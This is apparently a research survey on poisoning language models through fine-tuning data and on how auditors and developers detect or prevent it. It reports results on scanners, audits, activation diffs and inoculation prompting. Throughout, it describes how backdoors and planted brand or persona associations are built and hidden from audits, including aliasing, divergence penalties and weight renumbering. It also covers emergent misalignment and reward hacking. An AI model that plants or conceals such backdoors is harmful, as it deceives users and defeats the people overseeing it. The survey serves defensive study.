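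The way the traces were made helps explain how the association carried over from chemistry to privacy. For each trace, the researchers instructed an existing reasoning model to recommend NordVPN while answering a privacy question, then had a language model merge that reasoning into the chemistry solution. A trace might, for example, compare choosing reagents carefully with protecting research data on a public network. The training set therefore contained reasoning that connected privacy with NordVPN, even though it had no privacy questions.

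### What an inspector could see

| Route | Poisoned examples | What a careful reader could find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | All, usually 10,000 | Only numbers | Cats in 91.1% of answers |
| Phantom Transfer | All, up to 52,000 | Short answers with a few telling expressions | Target in 33% to 80% of GPT-4.1's answers |
| Poisoned teacher | 25 of 10,000 | The brand in 25 of the teacher's examples and about 350 of the student's | Brand in 76.9% of review summaries |
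| Thought-Transfer | 10 of 1,000 | The product inside the reasoning | Product in 69% to 79% of answers on the target subject |

In the last two rows, searching for the brand would find the poison immediately, but the inspector would have to know which name to search for. Automatic checks that weren't given the name did poorly. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace's consistency. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 14% of clean traces, this check caught 18% of the poisoned ones. In a dataset with 10 poisoned traces among 1,000, it would remove about two poisoned traces and 139 clean ones.

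The better-hidden signals require control of much more of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that mixing in answers from an unbiased teacher weakened their attack, and that its success followed the share of poisoned examples and not their number. This seems to contradict the German number lists, where clean data strengthened the link to Michael. But there the name set the poisoned examples apart. If nothing does, the model can tie the trait only to the task, and the ridge-regression formula from those experiments reduces to roughly

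t = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

Here t depends only on the share of poisoned examples, as in the experiments. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 would give a t of 0.01, so adding a few to someone else's dataset should have very little effect.

The type of request also matters. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time. It did so less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to moderately open requests. An attacker would therefore do best to supply a dataset made up entirely of answers to open-ended requests. A developer who trains on a single model's outputs creates the same conditions without an attacker, because any of that model's preferences can influence every example.

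## Finding a planted association in a finished model

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it can't search the data for poison. It can often get the base model as well, and most detection methods compare the two. Detection is difficult because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model in many unplanned ways.

### Why trigger searches fail when the task is the trigger

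Many backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Trying every possible sequence is impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid this search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples, which the models will often repeat when prompted in the right way.

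Their scanner gives a model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat. The model then writes a user message itself and answers it, and the result is often a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts pieces of these strings, two to ten tokens long, in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

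- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights.
- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the string.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

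Task-level poisoning uses no such string. Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on 18 task-poisoned models with planted names, four models with an explicit trigger and eight clean models. It detected two of the four trigger models, with scores of 0.86 and 1.00, but none of the task-poisoned models. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17.

The scanner still extracted memorized fragments of the planted content from all 18 models, and the complete content was among its top ten candidates for seven of them. But the scanner then tests each candidate as a trigger, and putting "Michael Jackson" in front of a request for a summary doesn't turn it into a request for a poem. In three of 12 models, however, a leaked string did act as a weak trigger, making the planted content at least 10 percentage points more common on other tasks.

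The two trigger models that the scanner missed never leaked their trigger, although it worked every time. Their training computed the loss only on responses, so they did not learn to write prompts, where a trigger appears. This may explain the miss, but Sun and colleagues note that their training differed in other ways. If it is the reason, the scanner could miss triggers in many other models, because many developers train on responses only.

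*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a similar failure for summarization models poisoned without a trigger. Detectors designed to find triggers caught fewer than 4% of them.

### Ranking tasks by how much the model has changed

Sun and colleagues propose an auditing method, Localize-and-Detect, that searches for the task and the planted content instead of a trigger. The auditor needs only query access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, and works from a list of 141 open-ended writing tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

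For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and at every position the auditor records the probabilities they assign to the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The divergence is zero when the models agree completely and reaches its maximum, 0.69 with natural logarithms, when they share no likely tokens. A task's score is the average divergence over all its positions and prompts. The three tasks with the highest scores go on to the next step.

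Suppose the base model gives "Guatemala" a probability of 1% at some point in a poem, the fine-tuned model gives it 50%, and the probabilities of the other words keep their relative proportions. The divergence at that point is 0.19, but averaging over 64 positions reduces its contribution to the score to 0.003. In the experiments, the target tasks typically scored between 0.23 and 0.28. Most of the score must therefore come from broader changes in how the model writes, which clean training on the same task would also cause.

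On the Llama models, the top task was always either the target or one of two question-writing tasks that also ranked high in clean models. One of these was in the clean training data, and the other ranked high without any training on it. These two tasks often took two of the top three places, so keeping only the top task would have found very few targets. A high rank means fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on a task, but it doesn't show that anyone poisoned it.

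### Searching the shortlisted tasks for new strings

For each of the three tasks, the auditor samples three responses per prompt from both models, up to 90 per model. The search then covers every string of one to six words that occurs in at least three of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

To exclude words that the model merely repeats from its prompt, a response counts only if the string contains a meaningful word that appears neither in that prompt nor in any base-model response for the task. The score is the share of responses that count towards the most widespread string:

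content score = largest number of responses counting towards one string ÷ all responses

If the score is at least 0.60 (54 of 90 responses), the audit reports the model as poisoned. If several tasks reach the threshold, it names the one with the highest score. It also lists the most distinctive strings so that a person can see what caused the detection.

The method worked best on one model trained on poems about Guatemala. The word "Guatemala" appeared in 78 of the 90 poems this model wrote and in none of the base model's, which gave it a score of 0.87. The audit listed "guatemala" as the most likely planted content.

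An even stronger attack made another model mention birds in 83 of 90 poems (92%). The search discarded the word because the base model also writes about birds in poems. The best remaining string was "hello", which appeared in 50 poems and gave the model a score of 0.56, four poems short of detection. Discarding the word caused the search to miss two of the three successful attacks that planted "Birds" in poems.

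Comparing word frequencies might have caught both, since a word can be far more common in one model's poems than in the other's without being new. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but they did try leaving out the comparison with the base model. The search then detected 107 of 108 poisoned models when given the target task, but it also raised a false alarm in 96 of 430 checks on clean models, where the full rule raised none.

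### How many poisoned models the audit found

The main test used 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had poisoned with 10, 30 or 50 examples, following the PoisonForge recipe. They planted single entities, categories and whole sentences, such as "The next year is 1997." They called an attack successful if at least 60% of responses to the target task contained the planted content.

| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
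|---|---|---|
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Content search raises an alarm when given the target task | 64 | 49 |
| Full audit reports the correct task | 56 | 45 |

The audit named the wrong task for one model and called the other 51 clean. Resampling the responses twice gave 55 and 53 correct reports, so sampling noise is small.

The detection rate for successful attacks is high partly because of how detection and success are defined. The content score and the attack success rate are both percentages of the same 90 responses, with the same 60% threshold. If the planted content includes a word that the base model and the prompts don't use, the search will always detect a successful attack on a task it checks. It detected all 35 attacks of this kind. The more informative cases are the three "Birds" attacks, of which it detected one, and 15 successful attacks with category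 targets, of which it detected 13.

Naming the planted content was harder. Among the 72 models with a single planted entity or sentence, the full audit ranked the exact content first for 12 and included it in a list of ten candidates for 25. An auditor will therefore often get only a clue, such as "1997" for the sentence above, and have to read some responses to work out the rest.

The audit also worked on other models. It reported the correct task for 61 of 108 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and for 37 of 38 successful attacks after full-parameter fine-tuning of Llama. But on Qwen it reported the wrong task 20 times, and 19 of those reports named a dialogue-summarization task from the clean training data. Those models were poisoned, so the audit was right to flag them, but it did so based on the wrong task.

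### False alarms

The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, a Qwen model that often wrote "make sure" when summarizing dialogues. In a second set of 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on the run. The one flagged repeatedly was trained to describe tables and used the word "record" in nearly every response. Both patterns came from the models' ordinary training.

One false alarm in 30 is consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%. The researchers also designed some of the search rules after looking at false alarms on these same clean models, so the rate may be higher on new ones. They later trained six more clean models, and the audit flagged none of them.

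When few models are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a site audits 1,000 models, ten of which carry a successful attack. At the measured rates, the audit would catch eight or nine of them and flag 33 clean models, so about four in five alarms would be false. But a person could quickly dismiss an alarm caused by "make sure", so the false alarms would be manageable.

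Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raised the number of correct reports on Llama from 56 to 65. The number of clean models flagged in any one run stayed at one of 30 and at most two of 48. Confirming the gain would require testing on a new set of clean models.

Checking all 141 tasks instead of three made the results much worse. The audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. The dialogue-summarization task caused most of these errors and scored highest in 20 of the 21 flagged clean models. The ranking by divergence never shortlisted that task for a poisoned Llama model, but it did for many Qwen models, which explains the 19 wrong reports for Qwen. Much of the shortlist's benefit therefore depends on whether it happens to exclude this one task.

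### Attacks that the audit misses

The full audit missed most weak attacks, reporting the correct task for 11 of the 55 models with attack success rates below 60%. It reported the correct task for 11 of 36 models trained with ten poisoned examples and 22 of 36 trained with 30. The average success rate of PoisonForge attacks on poems was well below 60%, so the audit would probably miss a typical attack. An attack that weak might still be useful to an advertiser, for example if it put a brand name in 40% of responses.

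Categories are harder to detect than single words because the responses are spread across the category's members. If half of the poems mention Costa Rica and a third mention Panama, neither country reaches 60%. When given the target task, the search detected 17 of 36 category attacks, but it caught 12 of these only because the poisoned examples repeated some other word, as in the attack that accidentally spread the word "shiny". An attacker who edited the examples more carefully would remove such clues.

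On long stories, the search detected only 5 of 36 models, mainly because only 3 of those attacks succeeded. Doubling the output limit to 1,024 tokens raised the number detected to 11 but also doubled the generation time.

A more serious problem for ordinary use is a varied training set. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with the same 30 poisoned examples but different clean data:

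| Clean training data | Target task in top three | Correct reports with three tasks | Correct reports with ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 40 tasks | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 tasks | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 chat examples | 12 | 8 | not tested |

The attacks themselves stayed about as strong. With 40 or more tasks, the clean data included a sentence-combining task, which ranked first in every model and helped push the target out of the top three. A longer shortlist solved this, but with only 20 tasks it also included the dialogue-summarization task and produced five wrong reports. An auditor who doesn't know how many tasks a model trained on can't tell how long the shortlist should be. The chat data didn't cause this problem, probably because none of it came from the tasks on the auditor's list.

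The list of tasks must also include the attacker's target. When the researchers removed the target from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and caught the other eight only because their attacks also affected other tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize from the pattern of divergence scores when the target was missing, but it raised a warning for only two of the 108 models.

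Having the right task on the list doesn't guarantee a detection either. The researchers audited 16 older PoisonForge models that had learned to plant years in summaries or in explanations of health claims. Both tasks were on the list, but the target reached the top three for only one model and ranked as low as 79th. The audit reported the correct task for one of the six successful attacks. Each model was trained on only ten poisoned examples, with fewer mentions than in the main test, so fine-tuning may have changed its writing on these tasks too little to affect the ranking.

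The auditor's prompts also matched the training instructions more closely than they would in practice. After the researchers reworded them, correct reports fell from 55 to 34. Much of this drop was because the attacks had weakened, but the audit also missed a larger share of the attacks that still worked, catching 25 of 36 compared with 42 of 52 under the original wording.

An attacker who knows that the audit searches for repeated strings can spread the planted content over several expressions. In one test, this weakened all 12 attacks, and the audit caught the two that still succeeded. In an earlier test, the researchers rotated the planted content through five aliases. One of the three resulting models still produced some alias in at least 60% of responses, but the share containing "1997" fell from 92% to 42%, and the search missed it. An opinion or a political slant would probably be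 much easier to hide from this search than a name, because names have few natural synonyms and opinions can be phrased in many ways.

### Locating other kinds of attack

Ranking tasks by divergence doesn't depend on repeated strings, so it may also work for attacks that the content search can't detect. Sun and colleagues tried it on virtual prompt injection, the attack by Yan and colleagues that added a line of code to Python programs. When they compared the poisoned models with clean fine-tuned ones, Python requests ranked first among 47 groups of prompts for all four poisoned models. In a second test with 14 groups, Python requests ranked first for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight pairs of clean models.

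They also tested the eight edited models from Concept-ROT, in which a subject such as physics acts as the trigger. The target subject ranked among the top three of 33 groups for seven of the models. A random ranking would put it there about 9% of the time.

These results are better than those for task-level poisoning, but the comparison was also easier. Concept-ROT changes the weights directly, without any fine-tuning on clean data that could change how the model handles other subjects. In the virtual prompt injection tests, the reference models had gone through similar clean training, which cancels out much of the ordinary change. An auditor of a downloaded model rarely has such a reference. The tests also covered only the ranking, which shows where an auditor should look. They did not check whether the content search would find anything there.

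### Traces on the first words of random text

An auditor with access to the weights can also compare the two models' internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning can leave detectable differences even when the models process text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject.

The researchers ran both models on 10,000 random texts and recorded the activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the network, at the middle layer. For each of the first five positions, they calculated

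δ = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the base model)

They turned δ into words in two ways. One applies the model's output layer directly to δ. The other, called Patchscope, inserts δ into the model while it processes a short artificial prompt and records which word the model predicts. They also used δ as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests.

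Patchscope produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" when applied to a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When the researchers steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-5 to use them to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice, six kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. With the clues and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The method is less reliable for specific claims. The agent gave a detailed description in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without them.

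The researchers think that δ reflects overfitting. Every training example in these datasets was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from the base model. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much that almost any such replacement harmed it.

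If the same explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the clues, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents made them much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers therefore warn that their models are artificially narrow and that real ones would be harder to interpret.

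This is a serious limitation for task-level poisoning. In a dataset with ten poisoned poems and 1,000 clean examples, Guatemala appears in only 1% of the examples, so training doesn't push the model to keep the concept active on random text. The paper doesn't test such a mixture, but its results suggest that δ would reveal very little about it.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods of this type on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They converted each method's output into ranked lists of words and checked how high a word naming the planted behaviour appeared.

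The best method subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the difference is strongest. To translate a direction into words, it estimates how a small change in that direction would affect the model's final output, averaged over ordinary text. The top ten words included one naming the behaviour in 11 of 12 settings.

For backdoors not designed to evade detection, a simple comparison of output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method. But the researchers could defeat both this comparison and the comparison of activations by penalizing the model during training for diverging from the base model on clean prompts. The backdoor then left almost no trace on ordinary text, although the weight comparison still found it.

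An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by renumbering the network's hidden units. The model works exactly as before, but subtracting the matrices now compares unrelated units. Renumbering doesn't affect the comparisons of outputs and activations, so an auditor should use both kinds of method. Someone who controls the training could presumably combine the two evasions, but an attacker who can only add examples to a dataset can't use either.

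The scores also overstate how well a real audit would do, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to pick it out of lists from every layer and could easily be misled, as the clean control models show. One method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in clean models trained on it with normal answers. The method had detected a string the model learned in training, which isn't necessarily a backdoor trigger.

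*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base model. Shone and Dunlap report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and preferences learned from number lists. The method needs no extra training or labelled examples, which makes it more practical than many alternatives.

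### Why internal signals did not help locate the task

Sun and colleagues found that next-token probabilities located a poisoned task more accurately than activations did, although activations contain more information than a model's output. They ranked the 141 tasks by how much the average state of the final layer differed between the fine-tuned model and its base, and ranked them again using the output of the final attention layer. The target task was in the top three for 25 and 29 of the 108 models, respectively, compared with 73 using next-token probabilities. The activation measures used fewer prompts, but with those same prompts, next-token probabilities still put the target task in the top three for 66 models.

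One likely reason is that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal state on every task, and a simple distance includes all of that shift, even the parts that don't affect the next word. The probabilities reflect only changes that affect the output. The researchers' next test fits this explanation. They measured changes relative to those in clean fine-tuned models, which removes the shift common to all fine-tuning, and the internal signals then put the target in the top three for all 108 models.

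This result required a clean model trained on the same task, and the attention signal mostly identified the task that the training had added rather than the poisoning. In a comparison of three poisoned models with clean models trained on the same tasks, the signal ranked the target task first in both models of every pair. It would have ranked poetry first whether or not the poems mentioned Guatemala.

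*SilentCall* describes a similar limitation for weights. Its poisoned models' weights differed more from the base model's than did those of a clean model trained the same way. But the size of that difference means little without the clean model for comparison, and to build one, an auditor would need to know how the developer trained the suspect model.

Even perfect localization would have added at most eight correct reports. The content search could detect 64 of the 108 models when given the correct task, and the full audit already reported 56 of those correctly.

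The researchers also tried to use internal states to find the planted content itself, by testing whether those states were unusual when a response contained it. Over 9,720 responses, the measure separated those with planted content from those without it barely better than chance (an area under the curve of 0.519, where 0.5 is chance). A poisoned model has learned to mention Guatemala in poems, so its internal states may not be unusual when it does.

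### Steering backdoored models

Researchers can also use steering to search for a backdoor or switch it off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported a mostly negative result from 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The concern was modified open models on Hugging Face, where more than 9,000 have names that advertise the removal of safety refusals. A backdoor would be easy to hide in one of these because users already expect the weights to differ from the original.

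The researchers took a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Steering along it suppressed the backdoors no better than steering along random directions, and no single setting worked for a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

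Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the auditor knows the planted behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. They considered triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. Their method learns a steering vector that produces the behaviour, then interprets it by comparing it with known features of the model. The method recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

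*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, reports that some techniques can detect that a model is poisoned, but none reliably finds the backdoor. An auditor could use such a technique to reject a suspicious model, but if a company were already using the model, the auditor wouldn't know which prompts to avoid.

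## Preventing unwanted associations during training

Unlike an outside auditor, a developer who does the fine-tuning has access to the data and controls the training. The developer can remove suspicious examples, change the prompts that go with them or stop training early. Each method has worked in some experiments, but most require the developer to know something about the unwanted association in advance.

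### Screening the data

A perplexity filter discards text to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability. Perplexity comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

A perplexity filter is suited to short prompts that contain an odd trigger string, because a few improbable tokens sharply raise the average loss per token. In a long response, one unexpected word has little effect on the average. For example, if "Guatemala" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 where it appears in a 300-token poem, it adds 9.2 to the total loss but only 0.03 to the average, so perplexity rises by about 3%. Ordinary poems probably differ from one another by much more than that.

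Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, for instance by comparing gradients. A developer could use one to look for the examples responsible for a mention of Guatemala in a new poem, but only after noticing the mention. The German answers to Michael would be harder to trace, because the clean number lists also helped create that backdoor.

Language-model judges, which can read for meaning, missed almost all the poisoned examples in the Phantom Transfer experiments, even when Draganov and colleagues described the attack to them. Judges that weren't given this description first read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes to look for. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples did little better at sorting single examples. Choosing between "clean" and four possible targets, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for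 guessing. Each example contains very little evidence of poisoning, but a model trained on tens of thousands of them can still pick up the preference for the target.

Rewriting the answers removed some visible clues, for example by changing "bin liners" to "trash bags". The preference for the United Kingdom survived, so recognizably British expressions can't explain most of the effect. The defences also failed against a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a password.

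The ten poems in PoisonForge would pass for a different reason. They name Guatemala openly, but nothing is wrong with a poem that does. A second model had already checked that the word fitted naturally, so a judge looking for clumsy insertions would only repeat the attacker's test.

Counting words within each task might work better, because "Guatemala" would appear in all ten poems and almost nowhere else. The developer wouldn't need to know which word to look for. But every task has its own vocabulary, so a count that flags "Guatemala" in poems could also flag "salt" in recipes. Sun and colleagues left defences to later work, so it is unclear how many false alarms this would raise.

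### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting keeps the suspicious examples but changes their prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples with an added system prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then used the model without that prompt.

In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated chat prompts in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with the inoculation prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered those chat prompts in English, but still often in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, about 60% of the model's answers were in Spanish. When only the Spanish half of the training data included the inoculation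 prompt, the model reliably answered in French.

This is probably because the prompt leaves the model less to learn. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the gap between its prediction and the desired answer is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and training pushes the model towards Spanish about a twentieth as strongly. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

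Other experiments support this explanation. A prompt that described the flaws in insecure code prevented broad misalignment, while a very similar prompt that did not mention them failed to prevent it. Another experiment first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected against learning to speak Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A prompt that relies on a learned entity association can therefore work as inoculation, but not reliably.

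With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a drop in emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

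Tan and colleagues tested a backdoor by combining 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts contained a special string, with 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. They gave every example the same system prompt, which described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. After training, the string had little effect under neutral system prompts. The developer in this test didn't need to know the string or which examples were poisoned. A system prompt that described an evil assistant without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

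The developer therefore has to guess roughly what kind of trigger to expect. "Michael" isn't an unusual token, and in the attacks that Sun and colleagues study, the task itself triggers the planted content. An inoculation prompt such as "You mention Guatemala in your poems" might help, but a developer who knew enough to write it could search the data for "Guatemala" instead.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

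Inoculation encourages a model to link the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, which can turn that prompt into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts can also trigger the behaviour. They call this conditional misalignment, because the model behaves well unless the prompt contains some cue from training.

After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

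Another experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in this format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten named Hitler at most 1% of the time when given no system prompt. One failed to suppress the persona, so the researchers excluded it from the later results. The other nine named Hitler almost every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. They also named him in many answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others.

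These results depend heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt used in training. A different prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The researchers could not tell in advance which prompt would be safer.

In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues found that training on insecure code can still lead to misaligned answers when the user in the data has asked for the code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues had found such data harmless. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and asked it questions framed as class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

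Later training on clean data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After a GPT-4o model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers, almost none of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, and 0.41% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for a Python string. The rates were above 20% for models trained on both kinds of data at once, although the amounts of data may also have differed.

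Training on a model's own outputs also helps. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. This advantage didn't carry over to every model.

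In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These two findings may explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs and reasoning. Anthropic's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they wouldn't have shown whether it had become a trigger.

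### When the wanted behaviour disappears too

A fixed training prompt can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants. If every example begins with the same sentence, a model can tie everything it learns to that sentence, and some of the learned behaviour disappears when the sentence is removed. Researchers call this conditionalization. In principle, any constant prompt can cause it, even one unrelated to the unwanted behaviour.

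The first experiments showed signs of this. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also became worse at learning to write in capitals, though Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in which inoculating a model against playfulness kept it from learning empathy.

Conditionalization also makes inoculation look more selective than it is. The unwanted behaviour may disappear in testing because the model learned everything less generally, and researchers can't distinguish this from a selective effect by measuring only the unwanted behaviour. Varying the wording of the prompt should make the wanted behaviour generalize more widely, but it may do the same for the unwanted behaviour.

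### A few clean examples under varied prompts

Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose stratified inoculation prompting to address both problems. It is meant for datasets where most examples show both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, so removing the bad examples would remove most of the useful ones.

The developer first picks out a small subset of examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted behaviour, which was 250 of the 5,000 examples (5%) in the main experiments. The developer repeats each of these about five times, so that they fill 25% of the training positions. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour: ordinary prompts, requests for the opposite behaviour, instructions to reject the inoculation prompt, and irrelevant statements, such as one about how long honey keeps.

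The researchers tested six pairs of behaviours on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured leakage, the average score for the unwanted behaviour across six kinds of prompt that didn't request it. They measured the wanted behaviour under an ordinary assistant prompt. All the scores run from 0 to 100:

| Wanted behaviour / unwanted behaviour | Leakage, ordinary inoculation | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all data clean | Wanted, ordinary inoculation | Wanted, stratified | Wanted, all data clean |
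|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| French / capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 | 67.1 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
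| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 87.1 |

Average leakage fell from 52.9 to 22.4, compared with 15.8 for models trained on 5,000 different clean examples. Some of the remaining leakage isn't due to training, because the untrained model already scored 27.8 for flattery under the ordinary assistant prompt. The wanted behaviour improved in five of the six cases. The exception was technical terms in financial advice. Even training on fully clean data gave a lower score there than ordinary inoculation, so the clean answers may have contained less jargon.

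Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. Repeating the same clean examples just as often, but giving them the inoculation prompt too, helped less than using the varied prompts.

A simpler alternative is to discard the mixed examples and train only on the 250 clean ones. One pass through them produced about the same leakage as the stratified method but taught much less of the wanted behaviour. With about 20 passes, leakage fell below that of the stratified method and the models retained most of the wanted behaviour, but the quality of their writing suffered. In the financial case, a filter rejected 287 of 600 answers as too garbled to score, so the low leakage there is hard to trust.

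The stratified method also reduced broader misalignment compared with ordinary inoculation. The share of harmful answers to general questions fell from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on harmful financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice.

The method is very sensitive to mistakes in the clean subset. Replacing 5% of the clean examples with ones that showed the unwanted behaviour raised average leakage from 22.4 to 29.7. Replacing 25% raised it to 43.8, and replacing 50% raised it to 58.9, which is worse than ordinary inoculation. Five per cent of 250 is 12 or 13 examples, about as many as the poisoned poems in PoisonForge. The opposite mistake, giving clean examples the inoculation prompt, had almost no effect on leakage.

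A developer should therefore leave any doubtful example out of the clean subset, which is difficult when the bad examples look harmless. The errors in this experiment were random, but a real classifier would tend to miss the subtlest bad examples, and the paper doesn't test how much damage those do.

The inoculation prompt still triggers the behaviour. In the French case, it produced a score of 90.6 for capital letters. Replacing half of the bad responses under that prompt with clean ones roughly halved such scores on average. The researchers also tried tying the behaviour to a password, in effect planting a backdoor. A company could then delete the password from incoming messages, though other prompts might still trigger the behaviour.

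### Stopping before the association spreads

Early stopping ends training once the model has learned the intended task, without changing the data. Schreiber and Goldstein tested it against emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings.

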